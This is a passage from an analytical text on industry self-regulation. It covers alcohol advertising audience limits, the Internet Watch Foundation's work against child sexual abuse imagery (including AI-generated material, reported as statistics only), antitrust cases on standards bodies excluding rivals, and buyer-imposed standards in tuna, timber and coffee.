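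### How many minors a compliant advertisement can reach

The trade associations for spirits, beer and wine now rely on audience limits. A company may advertise in a programme or magazine only if a minimum share of the expected audience is at least 21, the legal drinking age. The table shows how many people under 21 each limit would allow in an audience of 10 million. The compliance figures come from the FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), which also summarises the agency's earlier studies.

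| Period | Minimum adult share | Under-21s allowed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 50% | 5 million | Poor in the 1999 report; 99% in the 2003 report |
| 2004 to May 2011 | 70% | 3 million | 92.5% of placements in early 2005; 93.1% in early 2011 |
| From May 2011 | 71.6% | 2.84 million | – |

The associations raised their limits after pressure from the FTC, which asked them to tighten the 50% rule (FTC, 1999) and in 2008 urged them to reconsider the 70% rule once new census figures came out. The census showed that 71.6% of Americans were 21 or over, and the associations adopted that number. If the new limit had applied in early 2011, companies would have had to move only about 1.7% of their placements.

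A limit equal to the adult share of the population allows advertising to any audience that is no younger than the country as a whole. Under it, a toddler and a 19-year-old also count the same. About one American in eight was aged 12 to 20 in 2010, so a late-evening show with no small children watching could draw more than twice that share of its audience from this age group and still comply.

Percentages also don't account for the size of the audience. A national programme with 10 million viewers passes if 2.8 million of them are under 21, while a local radio show with 10,000 listeners fails if 3,000 of them are, although the radio show reaches about a thousandth as many young people.

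Advertisers can therefore comply almost fully with the 70% rule and still reach many people under 21. In the first half of 2011, people saw alcohol advertisements about 11.5 billion times on measured websites without age checks, and over 99% of the placements there met the rule. But 15.5% of the audience was under 21, which comes to nearly 1.8 billion viewings. To reduce that number much, the industry would need a far stricter limit or a cap on the total number of people under 21 reached.

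### Who handles complaints

The codes also restrict what advertisements can show, and the associations rely mainly on complaints to enforce these restrictions. The distillers' board consists of senior people from member companies, with outside advisers to break ties. Between 2009 and 2012 it considered 20 complaints, and found violations in three of the eight against members and ten of the twelve against non-members. Members may have behaved better, or the board may have been more lenient with them, but 20 cases are too few to tell. All three members and nine of the ten non-members found in violation agreed to act.

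The brewers' board has three members from outside the industry, but it sees a complaint only if the person who made it is unhappy with the brewer's reply. It reviewed one case in those four years and found no violation. The FTC recommended that the brewers start accepting complaints from competitors, who have the strongest motive to watch each other. The winemakers had received no complaints since 2008.

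The small number of complaints could mean that the advertisements were acceptable, or that hardly anyone knew where to complain. Companies audit their own placements, but the government did a good part of the monitoring for this voluntary code. The most thorough check came from the FTC, which ordered 14 companies to hand over audience figures for every advertisement in six months.

Australia's Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code has a complaints panel and also vets advertisements in advance, much as Meyner's office did. The alcohol industry holds three of the six seats on its management committee, and advertisers and the government hold one each. An independent chair has held the sixth since July 2015, according to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*. But membership is voluntary, and the scheme has no legal or financial penalties. *Australian alcohol policy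 2001–2013 and implications for public health* reports growing evidence of violations, so the government seat and advance vetting have not made up for the lack of sanctions.

### What outside researchers found

Researchers who judge the content of alcohol advertisements report much lower compliance than the FTC found for placement. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* identified five studies that compared online advertisements with the industry's codes. In one, by Noel and Babor, 82% of the alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline. Common problems in the studies included promoting heavy drinking and linking alcohol to social or sexual success.

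The 82% comes from a small sample, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a party scene promises social success. The FTC's 93% measures something much easier to count. The two figures don't contradict each other, but a legislator who hears only the 93% will get too favourable an impression.

*Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of policies against chronic disease in rich countries, found 27 evaluations of self-regulation, 17 on food, nine on alcohol and one on tobacco. Thirteen described partial monitoring, based on complaints or annual reports. Only seven described any enforcement, which was either minimal or not happening in practice. Twelve gave no details of monitoring or enforcement, so some of those schemes may have been stronger than they looked.

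*How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations*, another systematic review, found strong evidence against the industry's claim that self-regulation works better than law. *Harmful Marketing* goes further, saying that companies often disregard the American codes because no independent body enforces them. That criticism is too sweeping for the audience limits, which companies mostly met, but fairer for the content rules.

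### The industry's answer

The distillers and brewers both point to the FTC's approval. Peter Cressy, then president of the Distilled Spirits Council, said the 2014 report clearly showed that the industry directed its advertising to adults. The Beer Institute notes that its code dates from the 1930s, long before the recent FTC studies, which is a fair objection to treating the whole code as a response to them. The changes to the audience limits, however, followed the agency's requests closely.

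The FTC supports self-regulation, mainly because it is quick and saves public money. It also points out that most teenagers who drink get their alcohol from adults, and that teenage drinking has fallen sharply since the drinking age rose to 21. Stricter advertising rules might therefore achieve less than stopping adults from supplying alcohol. But the fall in drinking can't count as evidence that the codes work, because the higher drinking age could explain it.

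In 2026 the United States still banned broadcast cigarette advertising under federal law but let the alcohol industry set audience limits for its own advertising. Ireland, by contrast, has had a law since January 2025 that bans alcohol advertisements on television between 3 a.m. and 9 p.m., whatever share of the audience is adult.

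## Pressure from police instead of legislators: the Internet Watch Foundation

Tobacco and alcohol companies adopted advertising codes to avoid new laws. British internet providers faced no new bill, but they set up the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline for images of child sexual abuse, mainly because the police were threatening in 1996 to prosecute them under existing laws. The IWF also fits the idea of self-regulation only loosely, because Parliament had already made the images illegal and the providers wrote only the procedure for dealing with them.

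### The police letter

The police worried about newsgroups, public discussion boards whose messages and pictures each provider stored on its own computers. Possessing an indecent photograph of a child was a crime, and a 1994 act had extended the law on publishing obscene material to cover sending it between computers. The police believed providers might count as publishers of whatever their newsgroups contained. They had never prosecuted a provider for this, so nobody knew whether a court would agree.

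Early that August, Superintendent Mike Hoskins of the Metropolitan Police told a meeting of providers that if they did not deal with the problem, the police would have to, according to Newsbytes' *British Police Move To Stamp Out Internet Porn* (1996). Chief Inspector Stephen French then sent more than 140 providers a list of 133 newsgroups. The list began with groups openly devoted to child abuse but also included others, such as one for erotic pictures of cheerleaders. French wrote that if the providers regulated themselves, he trusted that "it will not be necessary for us to move to an enforcement policy".

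The government added a vaguer threat of legislation. In mid-August, Ian Taylor, the science and technology minister, warned that unless providers regulated themselves, calls for a law would grow and the police would inevitably act against them (UPI, *Britain urges Internet clean-up*, 1996). Once the providers had a plan, Taylor told Parliament that existing law already backed it and that "No new regulation is needed" (Hansard, 1996).

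Companies have less incentive to free-ride under a threat of prosecution than under a threat of legislation, because the police can single out a provider that refuses to cooperate, and that provider bears most of the risk. Other providers still had reason to worry about a test case, since a conviction would have shown that the law applied to them too.

The Independent's *Internet outrage as firm censors access* reported that the chairman of the Internet Service Providers Association (ISPA) told members they could be prosecuted and have their equipment confiscated if they ignored a police warning. A provider that lost its computers might be out of business before its trial. Pipex and BT stopped carrying the riskiest newsgroups, which Pipex's lawyer called a commercial decision, not a moral one. Demon Internet called the police request unacceptable censorship. Other providers objected that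 the pictures would move to groups with more innocent names, where children were more likely to come across them, The Independent reported.

### The Safety-Net agreement

The Department of Trade and Industry arranged talks between the providers, the police and the Home Office. On 23 September 1996 the industry published a proposal called R3 Safety-Net, in which "R3" stood for rating, reporting and responsibility. Its backers were ISPA, an association of the 28 largest providers, and the new Safety-Net Foundation, which soon became the IWF. Peter Dawe, a former chairman of Pipex, had started the foundation, and his charitable trust offered up to £500,000. Demon also helped to create the foundation, despite its earlier objections, and a Demon employee chaired the first funding board.

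Under the proposal, which *England's take on cyberporn* reproduces, the foundation would check complaints from the public and tell providers which material was illegal. Providers would remove it if the user who posted it did not. They hoped for some legal protection in return. If the whole industry agreed on what counted as reasonable steps, a provider that took those steps could defend itself against a charge of knowingly allowing its service to distribute illegal material.

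The proposal also called for users to rate their own web pages for sex, nudity, violence and language, but rating legal material is no longer among the IWF's main activities. The IWF also dropped material inciting racial hatred from its remit in 2011 and obscene material involving adults in 2017.

### From a report to a blocked page

The IWF received its first report on 21 October 1996, according to its *20 years of IWF*. Anyone can send a report anonymously. Since 2014 its analysts have also searched for material themselves, and their searches produced 63% of the reports they assessed in 2024, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025).

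An analyst first decides whether the material breaks British law. Looking at such images could itself be an offence, so the IWF has an agreement with prosecutors and police that protects its analysts. The analyst then traces the computer that stores the material. If the computer is in Britain, the IWF informs the police and sends the hosting company a notice. The company then has a legal duty to remove the material quickly, according to Devex's *Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)*. In 2025 the IWF sent British hosts 164 notices covering 951 web addresses. More than 88% of the pages came down within 24 hours, according to the IWF's *Geographic Insights*.

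If the material is abroad, the IWF contacts a hotline or the police in that country. Until the page comes down, the IWF keeps its address on a list that internet providers use to block their customers' access. The list dates from 2004 and held 6,923 addresses on an average day in 2025, according to the IWF's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being ‘failed’, warns charity* (2026).

No law required providers to use the list, but the government pressed them to. In 2006 a minister promised that every provider would block the sites on it by the end of 2007, and by mid-2008 blocking covered 95% of home broadband. Zen Internet refused at first because it doubted that the list worked, then joined in 2009. From March 2010 central government departments had to buy their internet services from providers that blocked the listed addresses.

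The IWF also gives companies a list of digital fingerprints, known as hashes, of images it has confirmed as criminal. A company can compare each new upload with the list and stop a known image before anyone sees it. By the end of 2024 the list held almost 2.9 million hashes.

Internet companies and other members pay much of the IWF's costs. In the year to March 2025 it had 210 members and an income of £7.05 million. The Home Office gave a grant of £526,000, about 7% of that income, and Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, gave £795,000. The industry chooses three of the 11 trustees.

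### Where the images went

| Year | Share hosted in Britain | Largest hosts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | About 18% | – |
| 2003 | Under 1% | United States (over half), Russia (23%) |
| 2016 | Under 1% | Netherlands (37%), United States (22%), Canada (15%) |
| 2024 | 0.34% | Netherlands (29%), United States (14%), Bulgaria (9%) |
| 2025 | 0.3% | Bulgaria (28%), United States (16%), Netherlands (11%) |

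The British figures for 1996 and 2003 come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *100,000th milestone for internet charity* (2013). The foreign figures for 2003 come from MarkJ's *IWF* (2004), a news item that gives 1997 as the year for the 18% figure. The other rows use the IWF's later reports.

Britain's share fell sharply, but that doesn't prove that the number of British pages did. The 951 addresses found in Britain in 2025 were 0.3% of the worldwide total of 310,437, but would have been almost 5% of a total of 20,000. As the IWF's analysts searched more widely and found more foreign pages, Britain's share would have shrunk even if the number of British pages had stayed the same.

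Comparisons with other countries give mixed evidence of the IWF's effect. In 2025 the IWF traced 20,475 addresses to France and 18,401 to Germany, about 20 times as many as to Britain. But it traced only 39 to Italy and 25 to Spain, so a country can have a low figure without the IWF. The speed of removal is better evidence, because it covers pages that were certainly in Britain and came down after a notice.

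The IWF has much less control over the problem worldwide. Its *URL analysis* describes how some commercial sites move from country to country to stay online. A few sites accounted for Bulgaria's rise in 2025. The Dutch total fell from 83,037 addresses to 33,788 in the same year, which the IWF attributes to good monitoring and fast removal. The IWF's worldwide total still rose by 7%.

Reports grew from 41,877 in 2011 to 361,062 in 2021, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF of ‘prime importance’ in fight against growing threat*. Much of that increase may reflect the active searching that began in 2014. The foundation's *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) cautions against treating its findings as a measure of how common the material is worldwide, though the findings give no sign that it is becoming rare.

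Removing images hosted in the UK still has some value when the worldwide total is rising. It spares victims some further viewings, and blocking makes people less likely to come across the images by accident. Someone determined to find them can often look elsewhere.

### AI-generated images

AI makes the IWF's work harder because a hash only helps a company recognise an image that an analyst has already confirmed, not a newly generated one. In 2025 the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. Videos alone rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos of real children.

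The Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These numbers also depend on where analysts look, but children are reporting more suspected fakes too. In the same six months, a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of pictures they believed someone had faked or altered, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

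The IWF responded by campaigning for Parliament to criminalise AI models made to produce such images, and the government put the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. The IWF is also largely industry-funded, but unlike the tobacco companies, it was asking for more legislation.

### The Wikipedia block and the IWF's critics

On 5 December 2008 the IWF added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, to its blocking list. The article showed the original cover, which a member of the public had reported as an indecent image of a child. The IWF estimated that the block affected 95% of home internet users in Britain. Several providers also sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared computers to filter it. Wikipedia could no longer tell those customers apart, so its defences against vandalism stopped many from editing any article unless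 they logged in.

The IWF reversed its decision four days later. Its board still considered the image potentially illegal, but removed the page from the list because the picture was old and widely available. Neither reason affects whether the picture was legal, so the board was using discretion, much as a prosecutor does when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, but without a prosecutor's public authority.

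Critics objected that a private body was deciding what nearly the whole country could see, using a secret list and without a court ruling. Some providers showed only a "page not found" message, so readers and the site's owner might not know the page had been blocked. In the United States, French's original letter might have faced the same objection as the Rhode Island commission's lists of unsuitable books.

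The IWF replied in 2008 that it opposed censoring legal material. It also advises providers to show a message explaining why a page is blocked. In 2009 a software developer complained that the IWF did not deserve its charitable status, and a spokesperson said it had become a charity to put itself under closer scrutiny. When it relaunched in 2000, it had appointed an independent chairman in response to an earlier complaint that it favoured the providers who paid for it.

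The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) later asked Lord Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, to examine its work. According to the IWF's *Human Rights Audit*, he concluded that the IWF's blocking of child sexual abuse material was consistent with human rights law. But he also found that the IWF carried out public acts, so people could challenge its decisions through judicial review. The IWF's board welcomed that conclusion.

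Macdonald recommended that a retired judge handle appeals. An appeal now goes first to a manager, then to the police and finally to a former judge, but the IWF does not publish the decisions, according to *Internet Watch Foundation*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The group's *Internet Regulation Part I* (2020) called for independent supervision and authorisation as well as appeals.

Advance approval by a judge would be slow, since the IWF confirmed more than 850 reports a day in 2025. Publishing appeal decisions with the identifying details removed would be much easier, and would let outsiders see how the IWF handles doubtful cases, which should be a small part of its work as long as it deals only with child sexual abuse. Macdonald was more worried about adult pornography, where legality is harder to judge. He warned that if the government made a privately funded body handle the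 blocking of such material, the result would be a kind of censorship with no duty to consult a judge first, as Horten (2014) reports in *Adult content takedowns need judicial ruling, says former public prosecutor*.

### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 turned part of this voluntary work into a legal duty. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has set out measures that online services should take to detect and remove known images of child sexual abuse. Services can detect these images only if someone has catalogued them, and the IWF had been building a catalogue of hashes since 2015. It developed a free tool, Image Intercept, so that small companies could check uploads against its hashes without becoming members, and tested it in April 2025.

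This arrangement resembles co-regulation, but Ofcom alone enforces the Act, while the IWF supplies information that companies need to comply. The IWF also tries to influence the rules. Its chair has called on Ofcom to be more ambitious, and in November 2026 the IWF welcomed an extension of the protections to more sites, which it had worked on with Ofcom, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our history*.

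The Act makes the IWF's accuracy more important. In 1996 a provider that disagreed with the foundation could ignore it and risk police action. A small platform that now relies on the hash list to meet a legal duty has little reason to question an entry and no easy way to check one, because it cannot lawfully keep a collection of such images for comparison.

In the European Union, a temporary law had allowed companies to scan their services for these images voluntarily, but policymakers failed to extend it in spring 2026. The IWF said this left companies without legal clarity and called for a permanent law. Negotiations on one resumed in September.

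## When industry codes shut out competitors

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) developed a free tool for small platforms, but an industry body run by those platforms' competitors would have less reason to help them. Economists have long suspected such bodies of protecting the companies that control them, and AI labs now face the same accusation.

The argument that industry codes shut out competitors rests on four claims. Established firms write the rules. Complying has fixed costs, which burden small firms more. An industry body with the power to exclude firms can use it against its members' rivals. And a code written because Congress threatened to legislate looks public-spirited even if it keeps newcomers out.

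### Who writes the rules

Established firms wrote nearly all the codes described so far, but they didn't always have rivals to keep out. The nuclear utilities hardly competed with one another, while comics publishers competed for space on the same newsstands.

Most of the evidence on whether rule-makers profit from making the rules comes from professions whose associations decide who gets a licence. Licensed professionals tend to earn more, but some of the extra pay compensates for longer training and greater responsibility. Ogus reports that studies which allowed for this found strong evidence of excess earnings among lawyers, dentists, eyeglass suppliers and dry cleaners. The results for architects and some other medical professions were less conclusive. A more general study linked licensing to higher earnings in about half of the licensing systems it examined.

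Rules of conduct can also limit competition. Most professional associations have at some time banned their members from advertising, supposedly because touting for business was unethical. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) cites two studies that found eyeglasses cost more in American states that banned such advertising.

Not everyone accepts that profit explains these rules. Ogus cites the political scientist Barry Weingast, who pointed out that many restrictions cost members money and seem designed to reassure customers about quality. The licensing studies also concern associations with legal power over who may work, which the trade groups behind film and advertising codes never had, so the studies probably overstate how much a voluntary code can benefit those who write it.

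In *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, Kidd (2022) argues that people in an industry know their business better than officials do but are far more likely to protect existing firms from competition. Which of these matters more depends on the industry.

### Why the same rule costs a small firm more

Suppose a code requires every firm to spend $10 million a year on a testing laboratory. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for a firm with revenue of $100 million, which could easily be its whole profit. To recover the money from customers, the large firm would have to raise its prices by about 0.1% and the small one by about 10%.

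The argument that fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms applies mainly to codes that require testing, audits or staff, and many codes do not. A rule against cartoon characters in beer advertisements, for example, costs a small brewer almost nothing. Other rules hurt specialists whatever their size. The Comics Code banned most of what EC Comics sold.

A dominant firm may welcome a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. If a rule makes production more expensive for the small firms, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost does.

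Suppose the dominant firm sells a million units at $10 each. A new safety feature costs it 10 cents a unit, because it buys parts in bulk, but costs its rivals $1. The rivals cut production, and the price rises to $10.50. The dominant firm makes an extra 40 cents a unit, or $400,000, without selling more units. Its gain is larger if customers can't easily do without the product, because the price then rises further when rivals cut back.

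Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a more believable strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. A compulsory product standard might shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Unlike the safety feature, the $10 million laboratory wouldn't change the cost of making one more unit, so a small firm that survived would have no reason to produce less. The dominant firm would benefit only if the expense drove some rivals out or discouraged new ones from starting. New firms would be the most vulnerable, since they might have to pay for the laboratory before they had any revenue.

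Higher costs for rivals do not always harm customers. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) finds that the price can fall in some circumstances, and that society can gain if production moves to a firm with lower costs. The small firms' profits can also rise if the higher price more than covers their extra costs. The rule then works more like price-fixing than exclusion, and the small firms have no reason to complain about it. A law-review article also called *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1986) therefore treats whether rivals' costs have risen and whether the firm has gained the power to raise its price as separate questions.

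### Cigarettes after the broadcast ban

The 1971 American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising is a useful test of whether advertising restrictions shut out competitors, because television was an important way to introduce a new brand. The ban was a law, but a voluntary code that every manufacturer obeyed would probably have affected competition similarly.

Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the ban reduced competition. The leading brands had been losing market share before the ban, but their shares held steady afterward. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became more likely to stay with the same brand because they no longer learned about new ones. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban.

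By contrast, Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimated the manufacturers' market power between 1952 and 1984 and found that the ban had reduced it. The two conclusions may be compatible, since companies can keep stable market shares while competing harder on price. Holak and Reddy also found that demand became more sensitive to price. The ban may have hindered new brands without letting the old ones charge much more. Eckard found that profit margins rose, but the companies were also saving money on commercials at first.

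Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared 64 countries between 2001 and 2017, measuring concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and two equal firms score 0.5. The average score was 0.44, and a country's first advertising ban raised its score by about 0.06. Mirza's explanation is that established companies could rely on their existing reputations, while smaller ones could no longer build theirs.

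The increase was about 0.08 in developing countries, with no detectable effect in developed ones. Many developed countries had introduced bans before 2001, so this result may be weak evidence about the effect of their first bans. The estimates for partial bans also depended on how Mirza classified those bans, which matters here because industry codes are usually partial.

In Motta's model, advertising bans usually reduce the profits of the firms they cover, so cigarette companies did not necessarily accept restrictions to keep out competitors. Getting rid of the anti-smoking messages was a more obvious reason for the American companies to leave television.

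### How rule-makers have used their power

Some industry bodies have used their power to shut out competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order against a guild of 176 dress manufacturers that refused to supply shops selling cheaper copies of its members' designs. No patent or copyright protected the designs, so the guild enforced its own ban on copying. It sent inspectors into shops, held trials and appeals to decide which dresses were copies, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop.

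About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate with the guild, more than half of them because of its threats. Members sold over 60% of women's garments in the higher wholesale price range, so most shops needed at least some of their dresses. The guild also made rules unrelated to copying, which limited the discounts members could give and stopped them from supplying people who sold clothes from home. The Court called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" and held that the FTC could refuse to hear evidence that the guild's methods were reasonable.

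A single company can also misuse a respectable standards body. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a version that had a time delay.

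John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an inquiry about whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply himself, implying that such devices were unsafe, although a delay was harmless if the cut-off was high enough above the minimum water level. An ASME employee signed the reply, on ASME stationery, without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

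Hydrolevel complained, and ASME partly corrected the reply, but sales remained difficult. The company eventually sold its assets for salvage value. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable, even if its volunteers had acted only for their own employers' benefit. The Court reasoned that a standards body could otherwise avoid liability by not finding out what its committees were doing.

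### Political cover and legal cover

A threat of legislation protects an industry code more from political criticism than from legal challenge. American companies may jointly lobby for a law that would ruin a competitor, because the courts protect the right to petition the government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered whether this protection covered efforts to influence a private electrical code that many states and cities routinely adopted as law.

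A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed adding its product to the code. Steel conduit companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association that published the code, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390. The recruits broke none of the association's rules, but the Court held that voting in a private body by people with a financial interest in the result is not protected in the way that lobbying a legislature is.

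Despite official sympathy, the National Association of Broadcasters' television code didn't survive a legal challenge either. In 1963 the Federal Communications Commission considered making the code's limits on commercial time binding on every station, but the Justice Department later sued over those limits and other advertising rules. In 1982 a federal judge struck down a rule against promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The rule increased demand for the stations' airtime, because a company with two products and enough money for only 30 seconds had to leave one out or buy more time. The judge wanted a trial on the time limits, but the association settled the case and abandoned the whole code.

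Still, a code can protect an industry politically for years. The Justice Department did not sue the film studios over their control of theatres until four years after the studios began enforcing the Production Code strictly.

### The enforcement dilemma

An industry body has trouble enforcing its code if it can't exclude anyone, as Lorillard's resignation from the cigarette code showed, but shutting a firm out of the market may break antitrust law. In 1985, in a case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. The law is therefore most lenient when expulsion does a firm little harm, and so does little to enforce the code.

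An industry body can sometimes avoid antitrust liability if the government supervises its rules. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone wires to two Dallas securities firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. Congress had required the Exchange to regulate its members, and the Supreme Court accepted that this might justify some restraints on competition. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review this decision, and the Court held the Exchange liable. In 1975 the Court exempted the Exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the Commission had the power to review them.

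Dentists controlled North Carolina's dental licensing board, which told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board, though a state agency, was not exempt from antitrust law, because no one outside the profession was actively supervising it.

Companies can also reduce the risk by acting separately. If Nintendo decides on its own to reject unrated games, that is much easier to defend than an agreement with Sony and Microsoft to reject them.

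### Making exclusion harder

Open membership gives small firms a vote, but it also let the steel companies fill a meeting with their own people. An association that admits everyone needs limits on how many votes one company can control, or separate votes for producers, customers and outside experts.

Independent directors help only if they control the decisions that affect competition. ASME's problem arose in a subcommittee, far below its governing body. A rule barring people from interpreting standards for products their employers compete with would have stopped James and placed little burden on ASME. But ASME would have lost some expertise, because the people who know most about boiler parts tend to work for companies that make them.

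An excluded firm needs written reasons, a chance to reply, and an appeal decided by new people who don't compete with it. When Hydrolevel complained, the case went back to the same subcommittee, which James chaired by then. The Dallas securities firms could not prepare an appeal because the Exchange would not tell them what they had done wrong.

Exempting firms below a certain size relieves them of fixed costs, but a small firm may be able to do as much harm as a large one, and a firm just below the limit would have a reason not to grow. Sharing the cost avoids both problems. If the industry body ran the laboratory itself and charged each firm 0.1% of revenue, the firm with $10 billion would still pay $10 million, but the firm with $100 million would pay $100,000 for the same tests.

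Ogus suggests letting two or more industry bodies compete, so that none can charge too much or keep newcomers out. This works if customers can compare the bodies' standards and are the people the rules protect. Neither condition holds for chemical plants, whose neighbours may never buy their products, and chemical companies could join whichever body had the weakest rules.

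## Does self-governance need the state behind it?

An industry body that dares not shut anyone out needs some other way to make its members comply, and political scientists usually look to the state. The argument that self-governance needs the state has three premises:

1. Firms bear costs for the public's benefit only under pressure.
2. In a voluntary group, each firm gains by leaving those costs to the others.
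3. Only the state can keep up the pressure for long.

If all three premises are true, self-governance lasts only with the state behind it. This is the strong form of the shadow-of-hierarchy thesis. The weak form requires only a milder third premise, that lasting pressure usually comes from the state.

### Do firms need pressure?

Business writers in the 1990s disputed the first premise by arguing that good conduct often pays for itself. Eisner (2011) sets out their reasoning in *Private Environmental Governance in Hard Times*. Much pollution is wasted material, so a factory that emits less may also buy less material. A cleaner company faces fewer lawsuits, which can make its loans and insurance cheaper, and some customers will pay more for its products. Most research does find that companies with better social and environmental records make more money.

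Part of that link exists because profitable companies can afford to spend more on good works. Eisner also cites the political scientist David Vogel, who observed that companies usually go only as far as makes business sense, which keeps the improvements modest. A factory that saves money by using less solvent isn't bearing a cost for the public, so it is not an exception to the premise.

Executives whose companies face little competition are a better exception. Maurer (2017) points out in *The New Self-Governance* that they can follow their own convictions as long as the company breaks even. But a code that depends on one executive's conscience may end when that executive retires, and economists Maurer cites think that investors and competitors have been eroding this freedom since the 1960s. The first premise is still roughly right, at least for costly conduct.

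The second premise is also true of most industries, though free riding doesn't always ruin an agreement. Eisner describes a worse problem, in which firms with poor records join an undemanding programme, as some may have done with Responsible Care, and the more serious members then leave. To prevent this, someone has to check on members and punish those that fall short. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that only the state can do this for long.

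### Buyers who set the rules

Maurer's main counterexamples are industries in which a few large buyers imposed rules on many small suppliers. A supplier with high fixed costs and thin profit margins has to sell a lot to survive, so losing one big customer can put it out of business. The buyer only has to find another supplier.

The buyers don't all have to agree. Suppose each cannery must sell 10 million cases a year to cover its fixed costs, and the whole market buys 50 million. If buyers of 42 million cases insist on a standard, the other buyers want only 8 million, too few to keep even one cannery open under the old rules. Every supplier then has to adopt the standard or close.

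Maurer describes six cases. Governments had some part in all of them, but it was rarely a threat to legislate.

| Product | Who pushed for the rules | Reach | Governments' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | StarKist, then two rivals | Firms with 84% of US canned sales | US diplomatic pressure and an official standard |
| Food safety | European supermarkets | About 65% of world retail food sales by 2006 | EU decided that formal regulation was unnecessary |
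| Fish | Unilever and the conservation group WWF | Over 100 fisheries by 2012 | Government scientists helped draft the principles |
| Timber | WWF, then Home Depot | About 10% of the world's forests, under rival standards | Austrian officials paid for much of the early work |
| Coffee | Four big coffee companies | 240,000 workers | German government helped start the scheme |
| Artificial DNA | A German trade association | German, Chinese and large American makers | US issued weaker guidelines |

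In the 1980s, newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins in their nets. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, agreed on rules with the campaign group Earth Island and stopped buying tuna caught in breach of them. Its two main rivals followed almost immediately. Earth Island inspected boats, docks and canneries at the industry's expense, and dolphin deaths fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. Maurer thinks official measures mattered little, since the industry doesn't seem to have changed its practices after the World Trade Organization ruled against the American standard in 2012.

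Tuna buyers helped reduce dolphin deaths, but so did governments. American law had restricted the killing of dolphins since 1972, and Congress was considering a bill on tuna labels when StarKist acted in 1990. During the 1990s, governments also placed observers on large tuna boats in the eastern Pacific and limited how many dolphins each boat could kill.

Timber is a clearer counterexample. Talks between governments on protecting tropical forests collapsed in 1992, so timber companies had little reason to expect a global law soon. WWF organised the Forest Stewardship Council to write standards, and its allies shamed retailers into asking for certified wood. Home Depot announced in 1999 that it intended to stock only wood from suppliers who met such standards. By 2002, companies representing about a quarter of the American market had expressed a preference for wood certified by the council.

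The timber standards had limited reach, however. Home builders, who far outnumber the big retail chains, kept buying the cheapest wood from small landowners. Timber producers also set up a rival standard with looser rules, which came to cover about twice as much forest as the council's. The two standards grew more alike as they competed for the same landowners and buyers.

The coffee scheme shows that having a few large buyers isn't enough if they buy too little. Growers spent money to meet the standards, but the western companies' demand for compliant coffee was only about a fifth of the supply. Maurer warned that growers might stop investing and let the standard decay.

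### The makers of artificial DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and by 2005 scientists had used it to recreate the polio virus and the 1918 influenza virus. A terrorist might do something similar. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began discussing how DNA makers should check their orders, but it moved slowly. In 2007 a small German trade association started work on its own rules.

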